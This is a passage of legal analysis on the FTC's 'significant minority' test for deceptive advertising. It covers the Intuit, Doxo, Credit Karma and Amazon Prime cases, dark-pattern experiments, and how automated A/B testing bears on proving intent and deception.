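The significant minority standard appears in footnote 20 of the 1983 Statement, where the FTC cited *Heinz W. Kirchner*, the 1963 decision that contains the Danish pastry example. There, the Commission refused to hold advertisers responsible for misunderstandings by an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of their audience. The case therefore supports both the rule that misleading a minority is enough and the limit on how small or unrepresentative that minority can be.

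Actual percentages have to come from the decided cases. Preston and Richards (1986) collected many of the older cases in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*.

| Case | Share who took the false meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rhodes Pharmacal* (1952), an arthritis remedy | 9% | Enough by itself, according to the Commission |
| *Benrus Watch* (1964), inflated list prices | 14% | Enough |
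| *Firestone* (1972), tire safety | 15% | Enough |
| *Firestone*, a separate alleged claim | 1.4% | Not enough |

Firestone had offered its survey as a defense, because 85% of those interviewed did not take the ad to mean what the FTC said it meant. The appeals court rejected that defense, finding it "hard to overturn" the Commission's decision if the ad had misled "15% (or 10%) of the buying public." The court was reviewing an agency's judgment with some deference. It did not decide that 10% would be enough in every case or that 8% would be too few, though lawyers sometimes treat 10% or 15% as a threshold.

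An even lower figure, 5%, comes from *A.A. Friedman* (1968), but Preston and Richards doubt that it belongs on the list. The people surveyed had not seen the ad and had only said whether they would expect to pay more when buying on credit. The Commission thought the ad could deceive many more than the 5% who said no. Intuit cited a 10% figure from another case, *Telebrands*, to argue that a tenth of customers would have to complain. Bedoya pointed out that the figure concerned how many people in a copy test must notice a message before the FTC can say that the ad communicated it.

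By these standards, the swapped buttons are probably deceptive, since they mislead 20% of visitors. But the percentages leave a wide gap between 1.4% and 9%, and a site can use experiments to find designs in that range that make a good deal of money. If 12% of visitors want the mailing list and only 5% of all visitors press the wrong button, sign-ups still rise from 12% to 15.8%, an increase of almost a third. A site with ten million visitors would mislead half a million of them while staying below the lowest share that Preston and Richards accept as a clear precedent.

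### Too low, or too vague?

The advertising industry has long complained that the standard is too low. The American Association of Advertising Agencies paid for a study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 people in shopping malls 30-second television clips, including commercials, news and entertainment. Each person watched two clips and marked six statements about each as true or false. About 30% of the answers were wrong. As Preston and Richards reconstruct the industry's argument, some misunderstanding is normal, so only the part above 30% should count as deception. Under that rule, an ad that gave 40% of people a false belief would be only 10% deceptive, and Firestone would have won.

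The premise is sensible, but 30% is the wrong number to subtract. It is an average across many different messages, and someone who hadn't watched the clips could have gotten half the answers right by guessing. Some claims are almost impossible to misunderstand and others confuse nearly everyone, so each ad needs its own control group. Neither side of this debate was entirely disinterested. Preston had often worked as a consultant and expert witness for the FTC.

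A better argument for tolerating some misunderstanding is that preventing it can also do harm. Adding qualifications for one confused reader in ten may bore or confuse the other nine, and advertisers may respond by leaving out useful information. This argument is much stronger for a thirty-second commercial about a complicated product than for a pair of buttons. Swapping the buttons back is easy and helps the visitors who wanted the list as well as those who didn't. When an interface design has an obvious, clearer alternative, misleading even 5% of consumers seems hard to excuse.

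The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A company can't find out in advance whether 8% is too many, and the phrase "significant minority of reasonable consumers" is also hard to apply because surveys don't separate reasonable people from unreasonable ones. In practice, the size of the group serves as evidence that its reading is reasonable. If a quarter of the public misunderstands a screen in the same way, it is hard to call them all foolish. If only 3% do, a judge has to look at the screen and decide whether their reading is reasonable. The percentage can also depend on which group is counted, as it did with Intuit's online filers, and choosing the group gets harder when software shows different screens to different people.

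A company could exploit a fixed limit on the share of users it may mislead. If the FTC set the limit at 10%, the company could instruct its program to find the most profitable screen that misleads no more than 9.9% of users. The company would then have to measure how many people it misleads, which is better than just counting clicks, but it would be deceiving those people knowingly and with apparent official permission.

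### The appeals court's comparison with fraud

Intuit challenged the order on many grounds, including that the evidence was insufficient and that the Commission had used too strict a test of deception. On March 20, Judge Edith Jones (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, held that the FTC could not try the case before its own judge. She did not rule on either of those arguments.

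The reason is that the Constitution lets Congress assign some disputes about "public rights," such as immigration and tariffs, to agencies, but claims of the kind that courts traditionally heard involve "private rights" and belong in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this distinction and held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to seek penalties for securities fraud, because the claim was too much like ordinary fraud.

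Jones also reasoned that deceptive advertising closely resembles fraud. She acknowledged that the FTC does not have to prove damage or fraudulent intent, but it must show a material representation that is likely to mislead. She considered a false material representation the essential element of fraud and deceit, so the claims "share a common core." She gave the differences little weight because Congress can make an old kind of wrong easier to prove without turning it into a new one. The Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way about securities fraud in *Jarkesy*.

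Some of her evidence for the resemblance is thin. She noted that the FTC's complaint used terms such as "deceptive business practices," but an agency enforcing a ban on deceptive practices would almost have to use that word. The historical evidence is better, since courts were already ordering businesses to stop using misleading ads and product names before Congress added "deceptive acts or practices" to the FTC Act in 1938.

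The court set aside the order and sent the case back without deciding whether the ads were deceptive. It refused Intuit's request to dismiss the case. If the FTC continues, it must do so in federal court, where it may need to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). In appeals like Firestone's, judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Commission, so the percentages from those cases may carry less weight with a trial judge who decides the facts independently. The FTC will also have to explain why it still needs an order, since Intuit stopped running the ads years ago.

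The holding covers only deceptive advertising. Jones expressly left open whether the FTC may use its own judges to hear cases about other deceptive or unfair practices, which might include a confusing checkout page or cancellation process. Judge James Ho joined the decision and, in a concurrence, attacked the FTC more broadly for combining legislative, executive and judicial powers. He didn't discuss what the agency must prove to establish deception.

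### Could intent come back?

The opinion offers little support for an argument defendants might now make, that if deception is a kind of fraud, the FTC should have to prove intent as fraud plaintiffs do. The court only needed the two claims to be similar, and it listed intent among their differences. Its decision was about where the FTC must sue, and requiring intent would extend it to what Congress prohibited.

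The older cases that Jones quoted favor the effect test. Under the rules of equity, which courts developed alongside the common law, a person could lose the benefit of a bargain because of an innocent misstatement. In *Smith v. Richards* (1839), the Supreme Court quoted the rule that a false statement that misleads the other party about the terms is a fraud in equity "whether knowingly or not." In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), it described a kind of fraud in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation." That description fits a company that leaves an experiment unwatched, because the company keeps the sign-ups even if it doesn't know what its program is doing.

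The comparison with fraud could still make the FTC's work harder in smaller ways. Jones mentioned in a footnote that a minority of trial courts require extra detail in complaints about deceptive advertising that "sounds in fraud." Under the federal rule for fraud cases, a plaintiff must describe the circumstances specifically but can allege knowledge and intent in general terms. If an automated experiment had shown thousands of versions of a screen, it would be difficult to say exactly which one misled people, and when. Intent may also affect how broad an order a judge issues, and knowledge can affect refunds and penalties. So lawyers will continue to fight over what companies knew, but probably not because knowledge has become an element of deception.

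### Doxo: the same test before a trial judge

A case in Seattle shows how the effect test works when the FTC does go to federal court. Doxo runs a website where people can pay bills to more than 115,000 companies and public bodies, most of which have no relationship with it. The FTC sued in April 2024, alleging that Doxo misled customers into thinking that it was the official way to pay and that they would pay only the amount of the bill. On May 21, 2026, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Doxo, Inc*, Judge Thomas Zilly of the Western District of Washington refused to decide either deception claim without a trial.

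In one example, people searching for the payment page of LabCorp, a medical testing company, could see "LabCorp | Pay Your Bill Online" as the first result, with Doxo's name above and below that headline but not in it. The linked page showed LabCorp's name in large type, and a disclaimer in small, light gray type said that Doxo was not affiliated with LabCorp. A later screen asked customers to wait while Doxo "validated" their bill details. Doxo had no access to the billing records of companies like LabCorp and was only checking details such as the format of the account number. At the end, the total for a $100 bill was $104.94.

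Zilly thought several of these features could mislead a reasonable person. But Doxo's disclaimers and its experts' testimony were enough to create a genuine dispute, so neither side could win before trial. In 2022, another court in the same district had found Doxo's disclaimers adequate in a private lawsuit. Zilly distinguished that decision partly because the earlier court had not considered the lighter color of the text.

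The evidence included 19 surveys Doxo had conducted of its own customers. Doxo's expert listed ten flaws in them, and employees said the surveys were meant only to track trends over time. The Western District of Washington admitted them anyway, as business records and statements by the company, because they could show that customers were confused. How much they prove is a question for the trial. A company that measures its customers' confusion, even crudely, may therefore be creating evidence that the FTC can use against it.

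Software also had a part in Doxo's advertising. According to Doxo's search-advertising expert, an advertiser submits up to 15 pieces of headline text and the search engine automatically combines three, which allows 2,730 possible headlines if any three can appear in any order. Zilly described this process, but he analyzed the LabCorp headline only by what a reader would make of it. He did not rule in the order on whether automation could be a defense, but his approach is consistent with an effect test.

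Doxo's ads and pages had also changed over the years, so Zilly had to decide which versions to judge. He used screenshots that an FTC investigator had taken in December 2023, partly because Doxo's alternatives dated from after the lawsuit began. In an earlier case against DirecTV, which involved more than 40,000 ads, the judge examined one closely and then asked whether the conclusion applied to the rest. Judging from a sample could fail badly when a bandit algorithm chooses what each person sees, because the version an investigator captures may be one that almost nobody else saw, and the version that misled the most people may be gone. Unless the company keeps records of what it showed to whom, the FTC may struggle to prove that a significant minority saw a misleading screen.

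The FTC did win on a different statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Under that law, a company selling an automatically renewing subscription online must disclose the main terms before collecting payment information. Doxo asked for customers' card details on one screen and revealed the $5.99 monthly price of its subscription on the next. The order of the screens was itself a violation, so no one had to estimate how many people it misled. Zilly left refunds and the deception claims for later and told the parties to try mediation by June 30.

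## Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers: what an experiment proves about deception

The FTC used Doxo's surveys of its own customers as evidence against it, and it used an A/B test as part of its evidence against Credit Karma, a website and app where people monitor their credit scores. Credit Karma had found that more people clicked on credit card ads that said "pre-approved" than on ads that described their odds of approval as "Excellent." The FTC cited the test to show that the company knew the wording gave people false certainty. But clicks alone can't show that, and an automated experiment may record only clicks.

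### Approved by email, refused by the bank

Members gave Credit Karma personal information to use its tools, and the company compiled more than 2,500 pieces of data on each of them. It also sent them advertisements for other companies' financial products. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the company told members from at least February 2018 to April 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for these products. One email had the subject line "Congrats! ... You're pre-approved for an American Express Card."

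The lenders had not approved these people. One lender explained that it did not preapprove, prequalify or preselect anyone for its offers on Credit Karma. For many offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the "pre-approved" members who applied, sometimes because of a bankruptcy or a thin credit history. When a member applied, the lender also made a "hard inquiry" into their credit report, which in many cases lowered the credit score of a member the lender then refused.

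Credit Karma qualified the claim, but not very well. In one email, it said below the "Apply now" button that approval wasn't guaranteed but that "90% of pre-approved applicants get this card." If lenders were refusing almost a third of applicants, the real approval rate for many offers was little more than two-thirds. Some emails had another qualification in fine print, more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

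Credit Karma settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, issued in January 2023 in the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, required it to pay $3 million, meant for members who had wasted time on applications, and to stop making misleading claims about approval or the odds of approval. PYMNTS's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Credit Karma to Pay $3M* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and did not use dark patterns. Because no judge weighed the evidence, the case is a better guide to how the FTC uses an experiment than to how much weight a court would give one.

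### What the test added to the case

The FTC blacked out how much the wording increased clicks in the public complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase was a few percent or a doubling. The FTC also quoted an internal document that attributed the click rate to the "certainty" that "pre-approved" gave people. From this the FTC concluded that Credit Karma knew the claim conveyed false certainty and used it deliberately.

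Credit Karma's internal explanation for the extra clicks is more damaging than their number. The company credited "certainty," which makes it hard to argue that people take "pre-approved" to mean only that they have passed a first check. Its training materials also told customer service staff to expect members who had been turned down to ask, "How is that possible?!?!?!" One support employee conceded to an exasperated member that if all Credit Karma could offer was a good chance, "then we should call it that."

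The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected to the FTC's attention to the test. ITIF's *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"* (2023) argues that Credit Karma broke the law by making a false claim, not by testing how well the claim worked. Businesses, charities, political campaigns and government agencies all run A/B tests, which help them communicate clearly. If regulators treat testing as a sign of guilt, ITIF warns, companies will face penalties for failing to predict what officials will think of their designs.

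The FTC would probably agree with the legal half of this. The only count in its complaint covers the false claims of pre-approval and 90% odds and doesn't mention testing, and the order doesn't forbid testing. The lenders' refusals would have shown that the offers were false even without the A/B test.

ITIF's criticism of the publicity is stronger. The FTC's press release said Credit Karma had deployed "dark patterns" and described these as designs made, "including with the aid of A/B testing," to trick people. But "You're pre-approved" would have been just as false in a printed letter, and the "dark patterns" label adds little to the charge.

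The think tank ITIF goes too far in discussing another settlement, in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over unintended purchases. ITIF argues that accidental purchases are common and not illegal on their own, and that the FTC's charge of billing without informed consent was not based on a confusing design. But whether a player consented depends partly on what the player thought the button would do.

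### Intent as a shortcut

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but proof of intent can save it work. The 1983 Statement contains two shortcuts of this kind.

One presumption concerns meaning. When an ad can be read in more than one way, the FTC normally has to show that the false reading is reasonable. If the seller intended that reading, the FTC presumes it is reasonable. The Statement doesn't explain why, but the obvious reason is that people who write ads for a living usually know how customers will read them.

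The other shortcut concerns materiality. If a seller intended to make an implied claim, the Commission infers that the claim matters to customers. In a case before the Commission, American Home Products had tried to distinguish its painkillers from aspirin. The Commission reasoned that the company would hardly have done so unless buyers cared what the products contained.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also presumes materiality when a seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that customers needed information the seller left out. The seller can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence that customers didn't care.

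The Commission hardly needed evidence of Credit Karma's intent to show materiality, because "You're pre-approved" is an express claim. The evidence was more useful for establishing what the claim meant to consumers. If the company wanted people to feel certain of approval, the Commission could presume that certainty was a reasonable reaction to the email.

The FTC can still prove both points without evidence of intent. It can often identify an implied claim from the ad alone. Where it can't, the Statement allows expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys, copy tests and "any other reliable evidence" of what people understood.

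### When a program picked the words

Suppose a program had generated 50 subject lines for Credit Karma and sent most members "You're pre-approved" because it drew the most clicks. Suppose also that nobody at the company had thought about what members would take the phrase to mean.

The presumption about meaning then doesn't apply, because nobody intended any particular reading. This hardly matters for a plain sentence such as "You're pre-approved," but it matters more for a layout. If a designer swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons so that people will mistake one for the other, the FTC can presume that the mistake is reasonable, but if a program swaps them, the FTC has to show from the screen itself, or from evidence about visitors, that reasonable people make that mistake.

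The case for materiality is much stronger. The Statement bases its presumption that express claims are material on the Supreme Court's remark that a business's willingness to promote its products reflects "a belief that consumers are interested in the advertising." A copywriter's belief could be wrong, but when a program chooses a phrase by testing it, the test results measure how much the phrase changed what people did.

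Materiality also requires a weaker kind of intention, to influence customers rather than to mislead them. The FTC presumes materiality when a seller should have known that a claim was false, reasoning that the seller "intended the information or omission to have an effect." A company that tells a program to maximize clicks has this intention, even if it doesn't know which words will get the most clicks.

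A test that counts applications is better evidence than one that counts clicks. If "pre-approved" brought more clicks but no more applications, Credit Karma could argue that the phrase made people curious without affecting any decision about a card.

People can also introduce intent into an automated process. An employee might tell a language model to make the offers sound certain, or might approve the winning subject line because it sounds certain. The case is harder if the model writes a rationale for each line, such as "conveys certainty," and nobody reads it. That rationale could hardly be called the company's intention, but it would be some evidence of how the line reads, as an expert's opinion would be, and an investigator could find it in the company's files.

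### Clicks, beliefs and false beliefs

Since the real figures are secret, suppose Credit Karma tested two subject lines, one offering "Excellent" odds and the other saying "pre-approved." It sent each to 1,000 randomly chosen members, and 80 clicked on the first and 120 on the second. The gap is about three times its standard error, so the wording almost certainly caused it.

The result doesn't show what the extra 40 people thought. Some may have believed the bank had already approved them, others may have believed they had passed a first check, and a few may just have liked the friendlier wording.

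The experiment also does not show whether their beliefs were false. If American Express had approved everyone on the list, the same people would have clicked on the same email, and the ad would have been honest. The evidence that the "pre-approved" claim was false came from the lenders.

Even the comparison version may have misled people. In a comment on the FTC's blog post announcing the settlement, an anonymous reader complained that Credit Karma always showed "excellent approval odds" for two lenders, neither of which had approved the reader's application. One comment proves very little, but whenever both versions in a test mislead people, the difference between them understates the effect of misleading wording. A test between two equally misleading versions could show no difference at all.

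| Question | Evidence against Credit Karma | What an unwatched program might leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Did the wording change what people did? | The A/B test | Click counts |
| What did people think it meant? | The document about "certainty," training materials, complaints | Complaints, if someone can match them to versions |
| Was that belief false? | The lenders' refusals, and one lender's statement that it did not preapprove anyone | Refusals, if lenders report them |

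The most direct way for Credit Karma to fill the gap would have been to show each email to a random group of members and ask whether the bank could still turn them down. Suppose 15% answered no after reading "Excellent" and 45% after reading "pre-approved." The phrase would then have misled an extra 30 people in every 100. A few hundred answers for each version would be plenty to establish a difference of that size.

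The number of people misled can depend heavily on which belief is tested. The belief that the bank has already approved you was false for everyone who got the email, including those who later received a card, while the belief that you will get the card was false only for those the lender would refuse. If lenders would refuse a third of the extra 30, the phrase misled 30 people in 100 on the first belief but only 10 on the second. Thirty is comfortably a significant minority, but 10 is near the bottom of the range in the older cases. The belief about the bank's decision seems to be the right one to test, because "pre-approved" describes a decision somebody has already made.

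Refunds and cancellations are easier to collect, since a shop already records them. If the version with more sales also has a higher refund rate, some of its extra buyers probably got something they hadn't expected. But people return things for many reasons, and many people who were misled never ask for their money back. Credit Karma's members had bought nothing it could refund, so in that case the refusals had to serve as the evidence instead.

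Even fewer people complain, but they do so in their own words, so a complaint can reveal the false belief itself. The FTC advises companies to review complaints regularly and to listen to what people tell customer service representatives. A company running an automated experiment also has to record which version each person saw. Otherwise it may know that people are confused without knowing which of fifty screens confused them.

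### The identity-protection experiments

Companies rarely publish their experiments, so outside researchers have had to run their own. In the best known, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered 1,963 participants an identity theft protection plan. The participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody was charged, and the researchers told them the truth at the end.

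The control group could simply accept or decline, while the mild version made declining harder and the aggressive version made it harder still. The acceptance rates in the table come from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. The last row comes from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency, and it counts people who quit the experiment as having declined.

| | Control | Mild dark patterns | Aggressive dark patterns |
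|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Increase over the control | | 14.5 points | 30.6 points |
| Share of acceptances due to the design | | 56% | 73% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as declining | 11% | 25% | 37% |

The second and third rows measure different things. Out of 100 people who saw the mild version, about 26 accepted. About 11 of them would have accepted the plain offer too, so the design accounts for the other 14.5, which is 14.5% of everyone who saw the screen and 56% of those who accepted (14.5 divided by 25.8). A regulator deciding how many people a screen affected needs the first percentage, while a court deciding whether a particular subscriber really wanted the plan would care more about the second.

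The last row counts people who left as refusals, because the aggressive version annoyed some into leaving. This reduces that version's effect from about 31 points to 26, which is still very large. Strahilevitz's slides report that less educated people were significantly more likely to accept in the dark-pattern groups but not in the control group. An average can therefore hide a much larger effect on some customers.

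A second, larger experiment tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. Hidden information and trick questions probably work by creating false beliefs, but obstruction can work without creating them.

### A rule based on doubling

In an August 2019 draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz suggested a "quantitative bright-line rule" that the published version's abstract omits. Roughly, the law would presume a dark pattern impermissible if it more than doubled the share of people who accepted an offer. Both versions of the identity-protection screen would exceed that threshold, because the mild one multiplied acceptance by 2.3 and the aggressive one by 3.7.

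Doubling is not an entirely arbitrary threshold, because it corresponds to the usual standard of proof in a civil case, "more likely than not." Let *c* be the acceptance rate on a neutral screen and *d* the rate on the screen in question. The share of acceptances due to the design is (*d* − *c*)/*d*, which is more than half exactly when *d* is more than twice *c*. In that case, a randomly chosen person who accepted on that screen would more likely than not have declined the neutral offer.

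The rule is attractive for automated design because it needs only the counts that every A/B test already produces and doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. In the draft, Luguri and Strahilevitz defined dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. If a program swapped the buttons, they would not strictly meet that definition, but they could easily fail the doubling test.

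But the test measures the net change in how many people accept, not how many were deceived. The change can be larger than the number deceived, because people who accept when they are tired or worn down have no false belief. It can also be smaller, because some people who misread the screen would have accepted anyway, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In the swapped-button example, 20% of visitors pressed the wrong button, but sign-ups rose by only 15.2 percentage points, because out of every 1,000 visitors, 176 joined by mistake and 24 who meant to join did not.

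Those canceled mistakes also distort the other calculation. For the swapped buttons, the formula attributes 56% of sign-ups to the design (15.2 divided by 27.2), but 176 of the 272 subscribers, or 65%, had joined by accident. The formula is exact only if everyone who would have accepted the neutral offer also accepts under the design being tested.

The doubling rule's result depends heavily on how popular the offer already was. If 12% of visitors want the mailing list, the swapped buttons don't double sign-ups until almost 16% of visitors press the wrong one. Smaller shares were enough in the Commission's older cases, so the rule would allow some screens that are probably illegal already. If only 1% of visitors want the list, sign-ups double once slightly more than 1% press the wrong button, which is less than the 1.4% that was too few in *Firestone*. And if more than half of people accept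 the neutral offer, no design can double the rate, however misleading.

Honest changes can double sign-ups too, such as explaining the product properly for the first time or cutting the price. So someone has to decide that a design is a dark pattern before applying the rule, and has to choose the neutral screen to compare it with. A company could make its winning screen look harmless by comparing it with another that was nearly as confusing. The rule seems more useful for deciding which experiments to examine closely than for deciding which screens deceived people.

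### Newer experiments on privacy choices

More recent studies have mostly tested privacy settings instead of purchases, so they extend the identity-protection experiments without repeating them exactly. In the closest study, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025), Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues recruited more than 1,700 people, matched to the demographics of American adults, to try out a video streaming service. The service was fake but looked real, with actual film titles and artwork, and signing up involved six privacy choices.

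The researchers told half of the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some participants then saw dark patterns, including repeated requests to reconsider, less visible options, defaults that gave away more data, and extra clicks for anyone who refused. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?* reports that these designs influenced people in both groups, across income and education levels.

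Giving participants a goal makes this a better test than counting clicks. In an ordinary experiment, a person who shares data may have wanted to. A participant who was told to protect their privacy and shares data anyway has failed at that goal, so the researchers can count failures. They still can't tell from the choice alone whether the person misunderstood the screen or gave up. Kugler and colleagues also found that nagging was effective by itself. Because a nagging request can be perfectly clear, this is good evidence that a design can change what people do without deceiving them.

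*Designing Consent* (Lin, January 2026) describes a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw as they used the web. Placing options behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose. But users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not steer them. Under the doubling rule, no banner that raised this acceptance rate could count as impermissible, because a rate above half cannot double.

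Unlike the other experiments, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), which first appeared in 2021, reports no substantial effect on consent from a preset choice, a more prominent "Agree" button or an obstructed refusal. This doesn't show that the designs had no effect. People agreed to 93.8% of the requests, which left little room for any design to raise the figure. The estimates were also very imprecise. For obstruction, the plausible range ran from roughly halving the odds of agreement to multiplying them by 18.

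It also found that people felt slightly more control over their data when the screen replaced "Do Not Agree" with "Manage options," although the change made refusing harder. Most answers were near the bottom of the scale, but the result suggests that a screen can give people a mistaken impression that counting their clicks would miss.

### Keeping the results

Credit Karma's order also requires the company, for five years from January 2023, to create records of any consumer research or testing about its credit offers and to keep each record for five years. The FTC's list of such research includes A/B tests, copy tests, surveys, focus groups, interviews, eye tracking and recordings of people using the site. The company must also keep complaints and a copy of each materially different advertisement. Each violation of the order could cost up to $46,517, at the rate then in force.

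These records would supply much of the evidence that a click count lacks, but the order doesn't require Credit Karma to run any particular kind of test. The company would comply if it ran only A/B tests that counted clicks, and kept every result, even if it never learned what anyone believed. The duty to keep each advertisement also doesn't expressly require a list of who saw it. For a bandit algorithm that changes its mix of screens every hour, investigators would want a log of the version, time and result of each visit.

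The law firm Venable (2022) read the requirement differently, as a signal that the FTC treats test results as evidence of "misconduct or bad motive," and called this a potentially worrisome development. Doxo's experience with its surveys makes the worry understandable, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to ask customers whether they understand a screen.

That would often be bad advice. Under an effect test, avoiding the question doesn't avoid liability, though it may affect penalties that depend on knowledge. It also gives up the best defense. If Credit Karma had asked its members and found that nearly all of them knew the bank could still refuse, it would have had strong evidence against the FTC's claim about certainty. And a company that measures only clicks still creates a record of how much the wording earned, with no evidence that customers understood it.

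## Amazon Prime: why a company's knowledge matters when its intent does not

Amazon surveyed people who had canceled Prime, its subscription for fast delivery, video and other benefits, and many said they had never meant to join. The FTC sued in June 2023, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The FTC did not have to prove that anyone at Amazon wanted to trick people. But $1 billion of the total was a civil penalty, and a company owes that kind of penalty only if it knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.

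### Getting in and getting out

Prime cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), subscription fees brought in $25 billion a year, and Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. The program in the swapped-button example was designed to increase a similar measure.

Shoppers often saw several offers to join Prime while checking out. The *Order* (2025) issued on September 17 by Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington reproduces many of the screens. On one, a large orange button read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery." Pressing it enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. To continue without joining, the shopper had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery." The FTC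 alleged that the price and the automatic renewal appeared only in small print at the bottom of such pages.

On an earlier page, shoppers chose a delivery speed. The FTC alleged that Amazon preselected the option that came with a Prime trial and did not show the price there. Shoppers who kept that option reached another page where they could still decline the trial. The final checkout page used the word "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments." Amazon also told some shoppers whose orders already qualified for free shipping that they would save money by joining.

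Amazon personalized the page that had the orange button, using details such as a customer's past dealings with the company and the items in the cart. Chun's reasoning did not depend on how Amazon chose between versions.

Amazon called its online cancellation process "Iliad," which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's long war. Members had to go through a marketing page and a page of alternative plans before reaching the button that ended their membership. On the first page, a button labeled "Cancel My Benefits" did not cancel anything. Amazon relabeled it "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, partly because the European Commission had raised concerns, but American members got the clearer label only in October 2022. In March 2023, again in response to regulators, Amazon cut the American process to two pages.

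### What Amazon's research showed

The FTC built much of its case on Amazon's internal documents. It alleged that an Amazon survey in early 2019 measured how many people canceled because they had never intended to join, and that in September 2020 Amazon estimated how many current members didn't know they had subscribed. The public complaint omits both figures, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was.

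A survey of people who cancel is also an imperfect way to measure what share of members joined by accident. Accidental members are probably more likely to cancel than satisfied ones, so their share of cancellations overstates their share of the membership. But the survey misses accidental members who never noticed the charge.

The documents Chun quoted are easier to interpret. In one, employees wrote that "customers sign up without knowing they did." In another, they called unintended enrollment "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. A team that tested Prime's content told Jamil Ghani, the vice president in charge of Prime, that some members "were not aware when they signed up."

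Some employees wanted clearer screens. The FTC alleged that Neil Lindsay, then the executive responsible for Prime, declined changes in mid-2018 that would have prevented unintended sign-ups. Another senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, allegedly told staff at a June 2019 meeting not to address the problem unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. The FTC also alleged that Lindsay and Ghani took part in a December 2020 decision to reverse changes that would have helped. Employees recorded in an internal memo that "clarifying" the process was not the right approach because it would be a "shock" to business performance.

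Chun found that Lindsay knew changes to the enrollment button had reduced unintended sign-ups. The company in the swapped-button example never had this information. A test that records only sign-ups shows that the clearer screen gets fewer of them, but on this evidence Amazon also knew that some of the sign-ups it would lose were mistakes.

One employee's message to Ghani, quoted in the complaint, describes well how a company can mislead people without planning to. The employee wrote that colleagues congratulated each other on gains from changing "a headline color, or the style of a table," but didn't notice that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for." This could be true of almost any team that watches only its conversion rate. But after the message, Ghani could no longer say that nobody had pointed out the problem.

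Other evidence suggests that the design was less accidental. The FTC quoted a draft memo from late 2020 in which Amazon's designers and researchers described the company's use of techniques "designed to mislead or trick users." Subscription Insider (2023) reported that the amended complaint also revealed parts of an internal document about "misdirection." However, the FTC chose these quotations, and no jury heard all the evidence.

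Amazon disputed most of it. Several employees testified that few customers had joined unintentionally. The company had set up a "Shopper Frustration" team, which one witness called very successful. Amazon's experts said the designs were common on other websites, customers understood them, and people could find and complete the cancellation process. The executives testified that they did not believe the screens were deceptive. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company and its executives had "always followed the law."

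### A statute with no intent requirement

The case rested mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the 2010 statute that Doxo also violated. It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, which lawyers call a negative option. The seller must disclose the main terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. None of these duties depends on what the seller intended.

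Amazon argued that ROSCA didn't cover Prime because people agree to join only once, by pressing a button. Chun disagreed because Amazon treats members' silence as acceptance by charging them until they cancel.

He interpreted the statute's other terms by asking how a reasonable consumer would experience the screens, as a court would in an ordinary deception case. A disclosure is clear if people can reasonably understand it, and conspicuous if they will readily notice it. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed."

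| What ROSCA requires | Chun's ruling |
|---|---|
| Clear and conspicuous disclosure of the main terms | For the jury |
| Disclosure before obtaining billing information | Amazon violated this |
| Express informed consent before charging | For the jury |
| A simple way to stop the charges | For the jury |

The one violation he found was that Amazon collected people's payment details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. Amazon replied that it disclosed the terms when it got consent to use those details for Prime. But the statute refers to "obtaining" the information, not to getting permission to use it, so the disclosure came too late. As in Doxo's case, the FTC could prove the violation from the screens alone.

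Both sides had evidence on the other duties. Some of the best evidence about cancellation came from what people did afterward. Many members who started the Iliad process without finishing it used no Prime benefits during the next 90 days. If the marketing page had persuaded them that Prime was worth keeping, we would expect more of them to have used it. Later use doesn't show why each person didn't finish canceling, but it's a much better measure than the number of members retained, and a company's software could easily calculate it for every version of a cancellation page.

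Amazon settled on September 25, a few days into the jury trial in Seattle. The FTC announced that the company would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and that the order also covered Lindsay and Ghani. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the case was only the third under ROSCA in which the FTC had obtained a civil penalty. The jury never decided whether the disclosures were unclear, whether members had consented, or whether canceling was too hard.

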